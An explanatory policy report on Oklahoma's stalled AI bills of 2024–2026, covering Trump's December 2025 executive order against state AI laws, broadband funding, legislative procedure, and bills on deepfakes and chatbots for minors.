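# Oklahoma's Stalled AI Bills of 2026 and Trump's Order Against State AI Laws

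## Trump's order of December 2025 and how Oklahoma makes its laws

In 2026, Oklahoma legislators introduced artificial intelligence (AI) bills that dealt with children's chatbots, state agencies, schools, deepfakes and campaign advertising. Eger (2026), in *Oklahoma holding back on AI regulations amid Trump’s order*, a June story for the nonprofit newsroom Oklahoma Watch, reported that nearly all such efforts had failed six months after President Donald Trump warned states not to regulate AI. Eger named a new law on AI in public schools as one of the few exceptions, and grouped Oklahoma with Florida and Utah as Republican-led states that had held back on regulation.

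That is a claim about timing. Eger quoted no legislator who blamed the order for a bill's failure, and several of the story's passages on the order also appear in a national article that Fortune (2026) ran on 14 June. The story's reporting on Oklahoma covers the bills, where they stopped, and interviews with some of the people involved. Judging whether the order affected the outcome requires some knowledge of what Trump ordered and of how many points in Oklahoma's own legislative process a bill can fail at without federal involvement.

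### What Trump ordered

Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025, a little over seven weeks before the Oklahoma session opened on 2 February. The three-page order, published in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), gives instructions only to federal officials, not to states.

Trump gave three reasons for the order: fifty sets of state rules make compliance difficult, particularly for start-ups; some state laws push companies to build ideological bias into their models; and some states regulate conduct outside their borders. As an example of a law that encourages bias, he cited Colorado's ban on "algorithmic discrimination", which he argued might force a model to give false results to avoid unequal effects on protected groups. A White House fact sheet from the same day, *President Donald J. Trump Ensures a National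 Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), cites more than 1,000 AI bills in state legislatures and a race with China. It criticizes California and Colorado by name, but neither it nor the order mentions Oklahoma.

Section 2 sets the standard for the rest of the order, which is that the United States should keep its lead in AI through a "minimally burdensome national policy framework". Section 3 gave the Attorney General 30 days, until 10 January 2026, to set up an AI Litigation Task Force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws that are inconsistent with that policy. The task force can choose its targets by that test, but a court would also want a legal ground. The order suggests two: a state law might unconstitutionally regulate interstate commerce, or existing federal regulations might already preempt (displace) it. The order also allows challenges on any other ground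 on which the Attorney General judges a law unlawful.

Section 4 gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days, until 11 March 2026, to publish an evaluation of existing state AI laws that identifies "onerous" ones and refers some to the Task Force. The order does not define "onerous", but the list must include at least laws that require AI models to alter truthful outputs, and laws that may compel developers or deployers (those who put a system into use) to disclose information in a way that violates the First Amendment or another part of the Constitution. The Secretary may also name state laws that promote innovation. Because the evaluation covers existing laws, it would not include bills still moving through a legislature.

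Section 5 contains two different funding provisions. The first concerns the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment program, or BEAD, a federal grant program for high-speed internet. Within the same 90 days, the Commerce Department was to issue a notice making any state with a listed law ineligible for BEAD's "non-deployment" funds, the money left over after a state has paid for construction. This restriction applies "to the maximum extent allowed by Federal law," which leaves its legal limit unspecified.

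The second part is much broader but commits the government to much less. It requires every federal department only to review its discretionary grants and determine whether it may attach an AI condition to them. Under that condition, a state without a conflicting AI law would have to refrain from enacting one, and a state that already had one would have to sign a binding agreement not to enforce it while the grant ran. This is the only provision that bears directly on a legislature's decision to pass a bill. The order names no particular grant program here, so nobody can calculate Oklahoma's share.

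The order also gave assignments to two independent regulators. The chairman of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) is to open a proceeding on whether to adopt a federal reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would preempt conflicting state laws. The deadline is 90 days after the Commerce list comes out, so a late list delays the FCC too. The chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, had 90 days from the signing to issue a policy statement explaining when the federal ban on deception preempts a state law that makes a company alter a model's truthful outputs.

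Finally, Section 8 directs two White House advisers, one responsible for AI and cryptocurrency and the other for science and technology, to draft a recommendation to Congress for a statute that would create a uniform federal framework and preempt conflicting state AI laws. The order sets no deadline for the recommendation.

### The exemptions, and what they limit

The order's exemptions are all in Section 8(b). The two advisers may not propose preempting otherwise lawful state AI laws on:

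- child safety protections;
- AI compute and data center infrastructure, other than generally applicable permitting reforms;
- state governments' own procurement and use of AI;
- "other topics as shall be determined".

These limits apply only to the proposed statute. Sections 3, 4 and 5 have none, so on the text alone the Commerce Department could list a child-safety law as onerous, the Task Force could challenge it, and the state could lose broadband money because of it.

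OK Energy Today's *Trump AI Order Could Impact Oklahoma AI Laws* (2025) reported that David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, said the administration would not challenge state laws on child safety, and later posted that the order did not mean it would challenge every state AI law. By June, according to Eger, the White House had extended the assurance to laws that prevent fraud and protect consumers. Such assurances carry some weight with a legislator deciding whether to sponsor a bill, but an administration can withdraw them without amending the order.

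The distinction matters in Oklahoma because sponsors relied on the looser reading. Representative Cody Maynard, a Republican from Durant who wrote three of the 2026 bills, did not believe any of them would have gone against the president's wishes, and Eger gave the order's exception for child protection as part of the reason. That was a reasonable forecast of what the White House would do, but too generous a reading of the order's text.

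### Why the order cannot void a state law

The Constitution's Supremacy Clause puts the Constitution, federal statutes and treaties above state law, but it does not list presidential orders. Congress can preempt a state law by passing a statute, and a federal agency can do it with a regulation if Congress has given the agency that power. An executive order is an instruction from the president to the executive branch, and Trump's cites no statute that lets a president cancel state AI laws. Section 9 requires officials to carry it out "consistent with applicable law". In Section 8, Trump asks Congress for preemption, which he would hardly need to do if the order had already achieved it.

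Stopping a legislature from passing a law is harder still. In *Murphy v. NCAA* (2018), a case about sports betting, the Supreme Court held that even Congress may not order a state legislature not to pass a law. Congress can still override the state's law with a federal one.

OK Energy Today wrongly reported a week after the signing that the order "blocks states from enforcing their own AI regulations". Hart Brown, an AI executive at the firm Saxum who often speaks on the subject in Oklahoma, described the order more accurately in Ponca City Now's *Trump’s AI executive order sparks state-federal questions over regulation authority*. He said states may still write their own rules, and the federal government may sue over the ones it dislikes.

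The order has no power over state law, but it can still discourage states from passing AI laws. A lawsuit costs a state money to defend even if the state wins, and a judge may suspend the law while the case goes on. A state could also lose broadband funds if its law is placed on the Commerce list. Legislators might wonder whether a new law would survive long enough to be worth passing. In June 2026, after the Oklahoma session had ended, U.S. House lawmakers proposed preempting state laws on AI model development for three years, according to the law firm Akin Gump's *Trump Administration and House Lawmakers Launch New AI Governance Initiatives* (2026). A member who wrongly believed that the order blocked state enforcement would also have had a reason to drop a bill.

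As of mid-June, Eger had found no indication that the White House had taken a state to court or withheld money under the order.

### Oklahoma's share of the broadband money

The BEAD threat is the only part of the order with a dollar amount attached for Oklahoma. Congress put about $42 billion into the program in the 2021 infrastructure law. According to Roll Call's *NTIA opens door to new federal broadband grants* (2026), the Trump administration later reworked the rules, under the name "Benefit of the Bargain", to favor the cheapest technology over fiber-optic cable, and about $21 billion was left after the states submitted their construction plans. NTIA, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, is the Commerce Department agency that runs BEAD.

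Oklahoma's allocation is $797,435,691. NTIA's *BEAD Final Proposal Oklahoma Overview* (2026), with figures from April 2026, puts the federal cost of the state's construction plan at $427,589,563, for 40,509 homes, businesses and other locations. The order puts the remaining $369,846,128, about 46 percent of the allocation, at risk.

KGOU's *Feds approve Oklahoma's plan to get more people online* (2026) described a $574 million plan, down from $797 million. The difference is $223 million, but the leftover is larger because internet providers are paying about $146 million of the $574 million themselves. The leftover had also grown since a 2025 draft of the plan, in which the Oklahoma Broadband Office expected to save $225 million, about $145 million less than the April figure.

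The sentence on listed laws does not cover the $427.6 million for construction. The remaining sum was large, but Oklahoma would lose it only if the Commerce Department listed one of the state's laws as onerous, and only so far as federal law allows. The state also did not have that money yet. Mike Sanders, the director of the broadband office, told KGOU in April that he was still waiting for federal guidance on how states could use it.

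NTIA repeatedly delayed the guidance. The agency had planned to publish it by 11 March, including which states might be ineligible, but on 6 March its administrator, Arielle Roth, postponed it to review comments, according to Broadband Breakfast's *NTIA Needs More Time to Issue Guidance on Non-Deployment Funding* (2026). In April Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick promised a plan within two months. In June Roth told a House subcommittee that it would come "this summer".

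On 3 September, NTIA issued a notice of a further construction round for places that earlier rounds had missed. It left other uses to later guidance and did not announce how much of the $21 billion the new round would take. *Senators Press NTIA on BEAD Non-Deployment Funds* (Keith, 2026) reports that six senators from both parties were still asking for the remaining guidance at the end of that month. States received their lists of tentatively eligible locations in early November, starting a process that *States Receive BEAD Cleanup Round Locations* (Neenan, 2026) describes as lasting nine months. Any construction money Oklahoma receives in this round will come out of the leftover funds, which would reduce the amount the state could lose over an AI law.

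### How a bill becomes law in Oklahoma

In 2026 Republicans held roughly four of every five seats in both the 101-member House and the 48-member Senate, and Governor Kevin Stitt was also a Republican. Democrats could not have stopped an AI bill that the majority wanted. When a bill died, Republican chairs, leaders or members had voted it down or, far more often, taken no action on it.

The first constraint, which applies before any debate, is that a House member may run only eight bills a year. Maynard told Eger that he had to pick his "very carefully". A member who runs three bills on AI has five left for everything else constituents want.

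The House then sends a bill through two layers of committee. The bill goes first to a policy committee, such as Government Modernization and Technology, which handled AI legislation in 2026. If that committee approves it, the bill goes on to an oversight committee with a broader field, such as Judiciary and Public Safety Oversight. The chair of either committee can let a bill die by never scheduling it, which leaves no vote on record and usually no stated reason. According to the Oklahoma House of Representatives, the Speaker, Kyle Hilbert of Bristow, makes committee appointments, is responsible for the flow of legislation and may vote on every House committee.

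A bill that clears committee goes onto the General Order, the list of measures that the chamber can call up for debate. Majority leaders choose which bills to call, and many stay on the list until the deadline passes. If they call a bill, the chamber votes on passage at third reading; the first two readings are introduction and referral to committee. Passage takes a majority of all elected members, 51 in the House or 25 in the Senate, so an absence has the same effect as a "no" vote.

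Several of the AI bills went through a local practice that legislators call striking the title. The Oklahoma Constitution requires a bill's title to express its subject, and a committee or chamber can deliberately remove the title. The bill can still advance and collect votes, but it cannot become law until someone restores the title. Members do this to keep an unfinished proposal alive while making sure that it comes back for another look. A vote for a bill with its title stricken is therefore weaker evidence of support than it seems, because some of the members who voted yes may only have been agreeing to continue the discussion.

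The second chamber starts over with its own committee stage, General Order and floor vote. If it passes the bill unchanged, the bill goes to the governor. If it amends the bill at all, the first chamber has to accept the changes or negotiate a common text, which both chambers then have to pass. A Senate bill with House amendments can therefore win large majorities in both chambers and still fail if the Senate never takes up the House's version.

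While the Legislature is in session, the governor has five days, not counting Sundays, to sign or veto a bill, and the bill becomes law if the governor does neither. After final adjournment, the governor has 15 days, and an unsigned bill dies. Overriding a veto normally takes two-thirds of the members of each chamber.

*Oklahoma's AI moment* (2026), an article from the State Chamber's news site, Oklahoma Business Voice, gives the session's two most important deadlines: bills had to pass third reading in the opposite chamber by 7 May, and the constitution required final adjournment by 29 May. A House bill still in a Senate committee on 8 May was in practice finished, but if both chambers had passed different versions of a bill, they had three more weeks to settle the differences. Lawmakers could also adjourn early if they agreed on a budget.

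The 2026 session was the second of a two-year Legislature. Unpassed bills can carry over from the first year to the second, but all of them expire at the end of the second. A sponsor who wants to try again in 2027 therefore has to file a new bill, which counts toward the sponsor's limit of eight.

The Commerce Department's deadline of 11 March fell about five weeks into the session, before most of the votes in the second chamber. But NTIA's guidance on which states might be ineligible for leftover broadband money had still not arrived by 29 May. Legislators had to decide on AI bills without knowing what kind of law would put the $370 million at risk.

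## Oklahoma's AI bills in 2024 and 2025, before the order

Oklahoma legislators considered AI bills in the 2024 and 2025 sessions, before Trump signed the December 2025 order. The order could not have influenced those sessions, so they are the natural baseline for 2026. Many of the same subjects came up again in 2026, in some cases in bills from the same sponsors.

### The governor's task force

In September 2023, Governor Stitt set up a Task Force on Emerging Technologies to study AI, including generative AI, which produces text, images, audio or video. He wrote in an order in the *Oklahoma Administrative Code* that the state should prepare for possible harms before deploying these tools across government, and decide how to "consume and/or regulate" them. He gave the group until the end of the year.

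The task force's 11 members reported in January 2024. They wanted the state to hire a chief artificial intelligence officer to oversee the government's use of AI, manage its risks and advise the governor and state agencies, according to KGOU's *How can Oklahoma address artificial intelligence* (2024). They also suggested ways to teach AI in schools and colleges to meet demand from business. StateScoop's *Oklahoma AI task force recommends government workforce reduction in final report* says they also proposed using AI to cut "redundant" government positions. Federal, state and local government employed 21 percent of Oklahoma's workforce, which the task force saw as a problem in a state with low unemployment.

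Most of this is advice on using and promoting AI, but some legislators were more concerned with how AI might harm people. In October 2023, Representatives Daniel Pae, a Republican from Lawton, and Arturo Alonso-Sandoval, a Democrat from Oklahoma City, led an interim study (an inquiry that legislators hold between sessions) on privacy, bias and the transparency of algorithms. Alonso-Sandoval filed several of the bills that followed.

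### The AI Bill of Rights and other House bills of 2024

House Bill 3453, the Oklahoma Artificial Intelligence Bill of Rights, came from Jeff Boatman, a Tulsa Republican who chaired the House Government Modernization and Technology Committee. It listed eight ways Oklahomans were entitled to information about the use of AI. For example, the Oklahoma House of Representatives' *House Committee Passes Numerous AI Regulation Bills* (2024) says people would have a right to know when they were dealing with an AI system and not a real person, and a right to opt out of having their data used in an AI model. Boatman's committee approved the bill unanimously on 20 February 2024.

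The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group for technology firms, had written to the committee to oppose it. CCIA (2024) objected mainly to the definition of AI, which it thought broad enough to cover an article written with AI, a recording with an AI-made backing track or a sports prediction. It wanted liability only where AI harmed consumers or put them at risk. CCIA also warned against relying on digital watermarks, which mark a file as AI-made. It argued that the technology had serious limits and that someone could put a watermark on a genuine recording to make people doubt it.

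That letter shows that industry was opposing AI bills in Oklahoma nearly 22 months before Trump's order. The House still passed the bill. On 14 March, members replaced its text, struck the title and approved it 89–0, with 12 members absent, according to LegiScan's *Votes* (2024). Cody Maynard, who would write three AI bills in 2026, signed on as a coauthor that day.

The last entry in Open States' *HB 3453* (2024) is the Senate's referral of the bill to its Judiciary Committee on 27 March. With no Senate vote or amendment, we can't tell from the bill's history whether senators shared CCIA's objections, had their own or ran out of time. The House's 89–0 vote is also weaker evidence of support than it looks, because members had struck the title.

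The same Senate committee had received another House bill eight days earlier. HB 3073, by Representative Neil Hays, a Republican from Checotah, would have made it a crime to publish or distribute a digital version of someone's name, image, voice or likeness without written consent and with intent to harm. Hays cited deepfakes that targeted the country singer Lainey Wilson. "Our goal is not to control AI," he said in the Oklahoma House of Representatives' *House Approves Legislation to Protect Against Digitized Deception* (2024). The House passed the bill 81–15 on 21 February. Senator Todd Gollihare was the principal Senate author of both it and HB 3453. Open States' *HB 3073* (2024) lists no action after the referral to Judiciary.

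Alonso-Sandoval's HB 3828 got a little further. It would have given the Office of Management and Enterprise Services, which runs central services for state agencies, and the Administrative Office of the Courts until the end of 2024 to list every system that used AI, and they would have had to do so again each year. Agencies that the central office does not serve would have made their own lists and posted them online. The bill also called for assessments to make sure that agencies' AI systems did not discriminate.

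The House passed HB 3828 on 13 March, again with the title stricken. The Senate's General Government Committee then approved an amended version but removed the enacting clause, which a bill needs to become law, and sent it to the Appropriations Committee in early April. Open States' *HB 3828* (2024) shows no action after that. The bill's failure is perhaps the most surprising of 2024, because it put no duties on private companies and the governor's task force had recommended closer oversight of the government's own AI only weeks before the session.

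### Campaign deepfakes

The two chambers also failed to agree on deepfakes in elections, this time because of the House. Alonso-Sandoval's HB 3825 would have banned deceptive deepfakes of candidates in the 90 days before an election unless they carried a clear disclosure. It exempted news broadcasts, publications and satire. The House technology committee approved it unanimously on the same day as HB 3453, but the full House never voted on it, according to Open States' *HB 3825* (2024).

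Senator Dave Rader, a Republican, had a similar bill, SB 1655, which would have restricted certain media during a set period before an election and required disclosures. It passed committee 10–0 and the Senate 46–0 on 5 March, according to LegiScan's *OK SB1655* (2024). Boatman agreed to carry it in the House, which referred it to the Elections and Ethics Committee on 25 March and took it no further. House leaders put neither bill to the full House.

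The idea came back in 2025. Eger reported that Representative Carl Newton, a Republican from Cherokee, wrote a bill that year to prohibit deepfakes of candidates or parties on the ballot within 90 days of an election, and that it never got a committee hearing. SB 894, a Senate bill, fits this description. Newton became its principal House author on 5 March 2025, the last action listed in BillTrack50's *OK SB894* (2025). LegiPlex's *Oklahoma State Representative Carl Newton 2025 Regular Session* (2025) lists the bill's introduction and a referral in early February but no committee report. The bill never left the Senate, so no House committee could have taken it up.

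SB 894 was closer to a labeling law than a ban. According to BillTrack50's AI-written summary, the bill would have allowed a deepfake within the 90 days if it carried a clear statement that AI had manipulated it. The label on an image or video would have had to be easy to read. Audio would have needed a spoken warning at the beginning and end, and at intervals in longer recordings. Candidates could have sued for damages or an order to stop the distribution, and the State Election Board could have imposed civil penalties of $1,000 to $10,000.

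In June 2026, Newton told Eger that he would "hate to limit" AI as a source of knowledge, because people should be able to use it. But he did not think anyone should use it to "hoodwink people", and he saw "some appetite" for a law against that. Hays had made much the same distinction two years earlier between the technology and the people who misuse it. Newton's bill was consistent with this moderate position, so it is hard to attribute the bill's failure to overreach.

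Senator Ally Seifried, the Claremore Republican who wrote the 2026 schools law, also introduced a disclosure bill, SB 746, on 3 February 2025, according to LegiPlex's *Oklahoma Senate Bill SB746* (2025). It would have let candidates sue over AI-generated media that misrepresented them without a proper disclosure. No committee acted on it.

### The attempts at a general AI law

Only two of the 2025 bills would have regulated AI in general. Alonso-Sandoval's HB 1916, the Responsible Deployment of AI Systems Act, would have required deployers to classify their AI systems as unacceptable, high, limited or minimal risk. The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, uses similar tiers.

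The bill would have banned systems at the "unacceptable" level. OK Energy Today gives the examples of social scoring, which rates people by their behavior or personal traits, and unregulated biometric surveillance, which identifies or tracks people by features such as their faces. According to BillTrack50's *OK HB1916* (2025), the bill would also have required deployers to assess their systems and to complete further evaluations and paperwork for high-risk ones.

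The rest of HB 1916 would have created an Artificial Intelligence Council, a program to train workers, and a regulatory "sandbox", in which companies can usually test products under supervision with some rules relaxed. The bill was ambitious for a member of a small minority party. The House sent it to the Rules Committee on 4 February 2025, the day after its introduction, and Open States' *HB 1916* (2025) lists no votes.

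HB 1916 had already been in the Rules Committee for ten months when Trump signed his order in December 2025. As a carryover bill, it was still formally pending, and BillTrack50 dates its death to 14 May 2026, but this timing alone doesn't show that the order stopped it.

HB 1899, the Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025, also proposed a new legal framework for AI. OK Energy Today reported that it stalled in committee, even though its sponsor, Representative Stan May, belonged to the Republican majority.

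### The bills that became law

The Legislature did pass a bill on sexual images in each year. HB 3642 of 2024 extended the law on child sexual abuse material to images generated or altered by computer, and made possession of each image a separate crime. In a statement from his office, Attorney General Gentner Drummond urged Governor Stitt to sign it, arguing that prosecutors needed the wider authority because predators were quick to exploit new technology. The Senate passed it 42–0 on 17 April and Stitt signed it six days later, according to Open States' *HB 3642* (2024).

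HB 1364 of 2025 did something similar for adults. Its author, Representative Toni Hasenbeck, a Republican from Elgin, had earlier written legislation on AI-generated images of children. Southwest Ledger's *Southwest Oklahoma Legislative Update* explains that sharing private sexual images of someone without consent, to harass or humiliate them, had been a misdemeanor since 2016. Hasenbeck worried that anyone with a smartphone could now make a pornographic deepfake from a screenshot of a social media or dating profile.

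The offense of sharing real sexual images without consent depends on whether the person in them had a reasonable expectation of privacy. That test is hard to apply to a deepfake, which shows a scene that never took place. HB 1364 addressed this by adding a separate category, the "artificially generated sexual depiction", and by defining AI and generative AI, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Governor signed Bill prohibiting nonconsensual sharing of AI-generated sexual images (HB 1364)* (2025).

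To commit the crime, a person must share such a depiction of someone else without that person's consent, and with a harmful purpose or reckless disregard for the harm. *Oklahoma*, a page in the law firm Orrick's tracker of state AI laws, lists the kinds of harm: harassing, annoying, threatening or alarming the victim, or causing physical, emotional, reputational or economic injury. The Oklahoma House of Representatives' *Hasenbeck's AI Revenge Porn Bill Signed into Law* (2025) describes the offense as a misdemeanor, and OK Energy Today adds that prosecutors can charge it as a felony in some circumstances.

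HB 1364 met little resistance. Mugglehead's *Oklahoma House approves bill banning AI revenge porn, sends it to Senate* reports that the House passed the bill 90–0. Digital Policy Alert dates that vote to 26 March and the Senate's to 30 April. Stitt signed the bill on 5 May, and it took effect on 1 November 2025, 40 days before Trump's order.

### Where the bills stopped

| Bill | Subject | Outcome |
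|---|---|---|
| HB 3073 (2024) | Harmful use of a person's likeness | Passed House; stopped in Senate Judiciary |
| HB 3453 (2024) | AI Bill of Rights | Passed House; stopped in Senate Judiciary |
| HB 3828 (2024) | State agencies' AI systems | Passed House; stopped in Senate Appropriations |
| HB 3825 (2024) | Campaign deepfakes | No House floor vote |
| SB 1655 (2024) | Campaign deepfakes | Passed Senate; stopped in House Elections and Ethics |
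| HB 3642 (2024) | AI-made child sexual abuse images | Became law |
| HB 1899 (2025) | General AI law | Stopped in House committee |
| HB 1916 (2025) | General AI law | Stopped in House Rules |
| SB 746 (2025) | Disclosure in political media | Stopped in Senate |
| SB 894 (2025) | Campaign deepfakes | Stopped in Senate |
| HB 1364 (2025) | AI-made sexual images of adults | Became law |

Both laws extended an existing crime to images made with AI. They punish the person who has or shares the image, and they create no new regulator. The bills that would have put new duties on companies, campaigns or state agencies all failed. Hays's criminal bill, HB 3073, also failed. It covered any digital use of a person's likeness with intent to harm, not just sexual images, which may be why 15 lawmakers voted against it.

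In 2024 the Senate stopped three bills that the House had passed, two of them in the Judiciary Committee, and the House stopped SB 1655, which the Senate had passed. In 2025 none of the four regulatory bills in the table got out of the chamber where it started. The Legislature had therefore become less receptive to regulating AI, or at least less active on it, well before Trump intervened. Members filed other AI bills in these years, but nine of the eleven in the table died without any order in place, so a long list of failures in 2026 does not by itself show that the order had an effect.

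On 17 November 2025, 24 days before Trump signed the order, Hays announced that he would bring back HB 3073 with minor changes (Oklahoma House of Representatives, *Hays Refiling Bill to Safeguard Against Deep-Fake Advertising*, 2025). The bill returned in 2026 as HB 3299, with rules for political advertising.

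## The bills that stalled in spring 2026: chatbots for minors, state agencies and AI personhood

Representative Cody Maynard, a Republican, filed three AI bills for the 2026 session. HB 3544 would have kept some chatbots away from minors, HB 3545 would have limited how state agencies use AI, and HB 3546 would have denied AI systems legal personhood. Senator Warren Hamilton, also a Republican, wrote a second chatbot bill, SB 1521. All four bills stalled in the Senate, though almost nobody voted against any of them on the floor.

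Press accounts differ on how many of Maynard's AI bills passed the House. The House votes settle the matter: all three did.

| Bill | Subject | House vote | Senate vote | Where it stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HB 3544 | Companion chatbots and minors | 96–0 | None | Senate General Order |
| SB 1521 | Conversational AI and minors | 90–0 | 43–0 | Senate, after the House amended it |
| HB 3545 | State agencies' use of AI | 96–0 | None | Senate, with no recorded hearing |
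| HB 3546 | AI personhood | 94–2 | None | Senate General Order |

SB 2085, another of Hamilton's AI bills, also stalled. It is not among the Senate bills that the House sent back in the first week of May.

### The two versions of HB 3544

In January, Hoodline (2026), a local news site, described HB 3544 as a ban on "social AI companions" for minors, with an exception for therapy under professional supervision. House committees later widened the bill, and the full House then narrowed it.

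The House Civil Judiciary Committee approved the bill unanimously on 19 February. Maynard said in the Oklahoma House of Representatives' *Maynard's Youth AI Protection, Young Entrepreneurs Act Pass First Committees* (2026) that he wanted to protect young people from "predatory practices embedded in certain artificial intelligence". The Judiciary and Public Safety Oversight Committee approved the bill a week later, according to the bill history in PolicyRisk's *Oklahoma HB 3544* (2026).

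The committee version would have barred companies from offering minors chatbots with "human-like features", a phrase that could describe many products. Companies would have had to check users' ages. The bill kept an exemption for therapy, set civil penalties of $2,500 and $7,500, and allowed private lawsuits.

The version that the House passed on 25 March covered far fewer products. Maynard, the bill's author, appears to have narrowed it himself: BillTrack50's *OK HB3544* (2026) lists his floor amendment and his further amendment to it. According to the site's AI-written summary, the amended bill defined a social AI companion as a system whose core function is to simulate a sustained personal, emotional or romantic relationship. The definition excluded customer service bots, general virtual assistants, search engines and anything that a company does not market primarily for companionship.

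| | Committee version | Version the House passed |
|---|---|---|
| Products | Chatbots with "human-like features" | Chatbots whose core function is companionship |
| Main duty | Check ages and keep minors out | Do not knowingly admit minors; take reasonable steps to keep them out |
| Penalties | $2,500 and $7,500 | Up to $2,500 per violation, or $7,500 if intentional |
| Enforcement | Includes private lawsuits | Attorney General |

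The change from age checks to "reasonable steps" would have given a company a fair defense if it took such steps and a teenager still got in by lying about his age. But the bill also let the Attorney General write rules that could have made age checks the expected step, so the cost to companies depended partly on rules that had not yet been written.

If a court counted each minor who used a companion as one violation, a service with 1,000 underage users in Oklahoma could have owed up to $2.5 million in penalties, or up to $7.5 million if the violations were intentional. That would be a serious amount for a start-up, though not for the largest AI companies.

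Adults could still have used companions lawfully. Deployers would have needed a protocol for responding to users of any age who expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm that included directing them to crisis services. App stores and internet providers that only host or carry a companion would not have counted as deployers. The law would have taken effect on 1 November 2026.

### A homework assistant that gives praise

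Suppose a 15-year-old practices algebra with an AI homework assistant. She solves a hard problem, and the assistant replies that it is proud of her and knew she could do it.

The committee version would have given the company reason to worry, because pride is a human emotion and a lawyer could plausibly argue that a chatbot that expresses it has human-like features. The argument would be weaker for "Correct, well done", since plain feedback need not suggest a person. To be safe, the company could have removed warm language for everyone, checked every user's age, or kept minors off the product, though excluding minors would be odd for a homework assistant.

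The version that the House passed would almost certainly not have covered the assistant. Its core function is to teach algebra, not to simulate a relationship, and the company sells it as a study tool, so one friendly sentence would not bring it under the bill. The bill might have covered the assistant if the company had advertised it as a friend who is always there to talk and designed it to ask about the student's feelings every night. Even then, the company could point out that it marketed the product primarily for homework.

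If the same student told the homework assistant that she wanted to hurt herself, the later version of HB 3544 would not have required it to respond in any particular way, because the bill required a crisis protocol only for social AI companions. By narrowing the bill, Maynard spared ordinary products from a ban but also exempted them from its most useful safeguard. SB 1521 could have filled that gap.

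### Mitchell's objections

Before the House voted on HB 3544, Oklahoma businesses could cite a public critic of the bill, the researcher Madeline Mitchell. On 17 March, *Mitchell warns AI‑chatbot bills could disrupt Oklahoma business, raise legal risks* (2026) reported on her analysis, in which she warned that the proposals could impose broad compliance costs, chill speech and cut off access to widely used tools. The article, which called Mitchell an Oklahoma AI leader, appeared in Oklahoma Business Voice, an outlet run by the State Chamber, which represents Oklahoma businesses.

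Her objections on cost and access were strong against the committee version, which might have required banks with friendly-sounding service bots, and makers of writing aids and tutors, to check their customers' ages. The later version resolved most of these problems by excluding customer service bots, general assistants and search engines. The remaining burden would have fallen mainly on companies that sell companionship, the sponsors' intended targets.

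The narrowing did less to address her concern about speech, because the bill still restricted what minors could talk to. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to minors. It upheld a Texas age-check law for pornography sites in *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), but that case concerned sexual material that states may already keep from children, and most conversations with a companion chatbot don't involve such material. However, courts have not settled whether a chatbot's output is protected speech. In May 2025, at an early stage of a case against the companion service Character.AI, a federal judge in Florida declined to rule that it is. Oklahoma would probably have had to defend HB 3544 in court and could have lost.

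The House passed the narrower text eight days after Oklahoma Business Voice published its story. The timing is consistent with a concession to critics, but Maynard may have had other reasons for narrowing the bill, which had focused on companions when it began in January.

### HB 3544 in the Senate

Senator Ally Seifried became the bill's principal Senate author in February, and Hamilton later replaced her. PolicyRisk gives no reason for the change. It left Hamilton and Maynard as the principal authors of both chatbot bills, since Maynard had become the principal House author of Hamilton's SB 1521 on 2 March.

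Hamilton presented HB 3544 to a Senate committee on 16 April. Citizen Portal, a service that uses AI to summarize public meetings, quotes him as saying that "this specifically refers to AI social companions". He contrasted these with AI that a legislator might use to draft a question about a bill. He also argued that a law needs penalties to be effective. He cited cases of young people who had allegedly harmed themselves after using companions, and research from the University of California, San Francisco.

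Members asked whether a parent could consent to a child's use. "That is not an option with this bill," Hamilton replied. If a companion encourages emotional dependence in any child, a parent's consent does not remove that danger. But a family might have a reason to want a companion, for instance for an isolated teenager, and the bill would have overruled that family's judgment, so Mitchell's worry about access still had some force.

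Senators also asked whether the Attorney General's office thought it could enforce the bill. Hamilton had not spoken to the office himself. He pointed instead to the bill's support in the House, where he said there had been few votes against it (there were none in the floor vote).

The committee approved the bill, and it went onto the General Order on 21 April. BillTrack50 lists two Senate floor amendments by Hamilton dated the same day. Judging by their file names, one would have replaced the bill's text and the other would have restored its title. Hamilton had therefore prepared the bill for a vote, but the Senate never held one.

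The title amendment also shows that the title was missing by 21 April. If House members struck it before voting, the 96–0 result is weaker evidence of support.

### SB 1521 and the case of Adam Raine

Hamilton's own bill began as another attempt to keep minors off companion apps. It would have required companies to verify users' ages or face steep fines, according to KGOU's *Bill limiting AI access for minors advances from Senate tech committee* (2026). On 19 February he told the Senate Technology and Telecommunications Committee that the suicides of several children had prompted the bill, and named Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California who killed himself in April 2025.

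Raine had been talking with ChatGPT, OpenAI's general-purpose assistant, which he first used for help with schoolwork, according to his parents' lawsuit against OpenAI. His case was the sponsors' best-known example, but the final HB 3544 left out general virtual assistants, so it probably would not have applied to ChatGPT. The case strongly supports safeguards, though not a law limited to companion apps. The bill fits the case of Sewell Setzer III much better. Setzer, a 14-year-old from Florida, died by suicide in 2024 after long conversations with a character on Character.AI.

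The committee approved SB 1521 but struck its title. PolicyRisk's *Oklahoma SB 1521* (2026) shows that on 23 March the Senate substituted a new text, restored the title and passed the bill 43–0. That vote, more than three months after Trump signed his order, is the clearest sign that the Senate had no general objection to regulating children's chatbots.

Maynard presented SB 1521 to the House Government Modernization and Technology Committee, which approved it 7–0. Citizen Portal's machine-written summary, *Rep. Mader presents bill to require AI systems to disclose to minors*, evidently misnames him. It quotes him as calling the bill "a child protection bill focused on conversational AI systems" and contrasting it with HB 3544, which he said had "a very narrow scope".

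By then the bill had a different purpose from the one KGOU had described in February. It would have required conversational AI systems to:

- tell minors that they were interacting with an AI;
- include safeguards against self-harm;
- avoid certain kinds of conversation with children.

The bill's official title in LegiScan's *Bill Text* (2026) also lists "preventative measures for minor account holders", enforcement by the Attorney General and a civil penalty.

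The two chatbot bills had come to complement each other. HB 3544 would have imposed a strict rule on a small group of products, and SB 1521 lighter duties on a much larger group. In the homework example, SB 1521 would probably have required the assistant to disclose that it was an AI and to have safeguards ready if the student mentioned self-harm. She could still have used the assistant. SB 1521 would also have come closer than HB 3544 to covering a case like Raine's.

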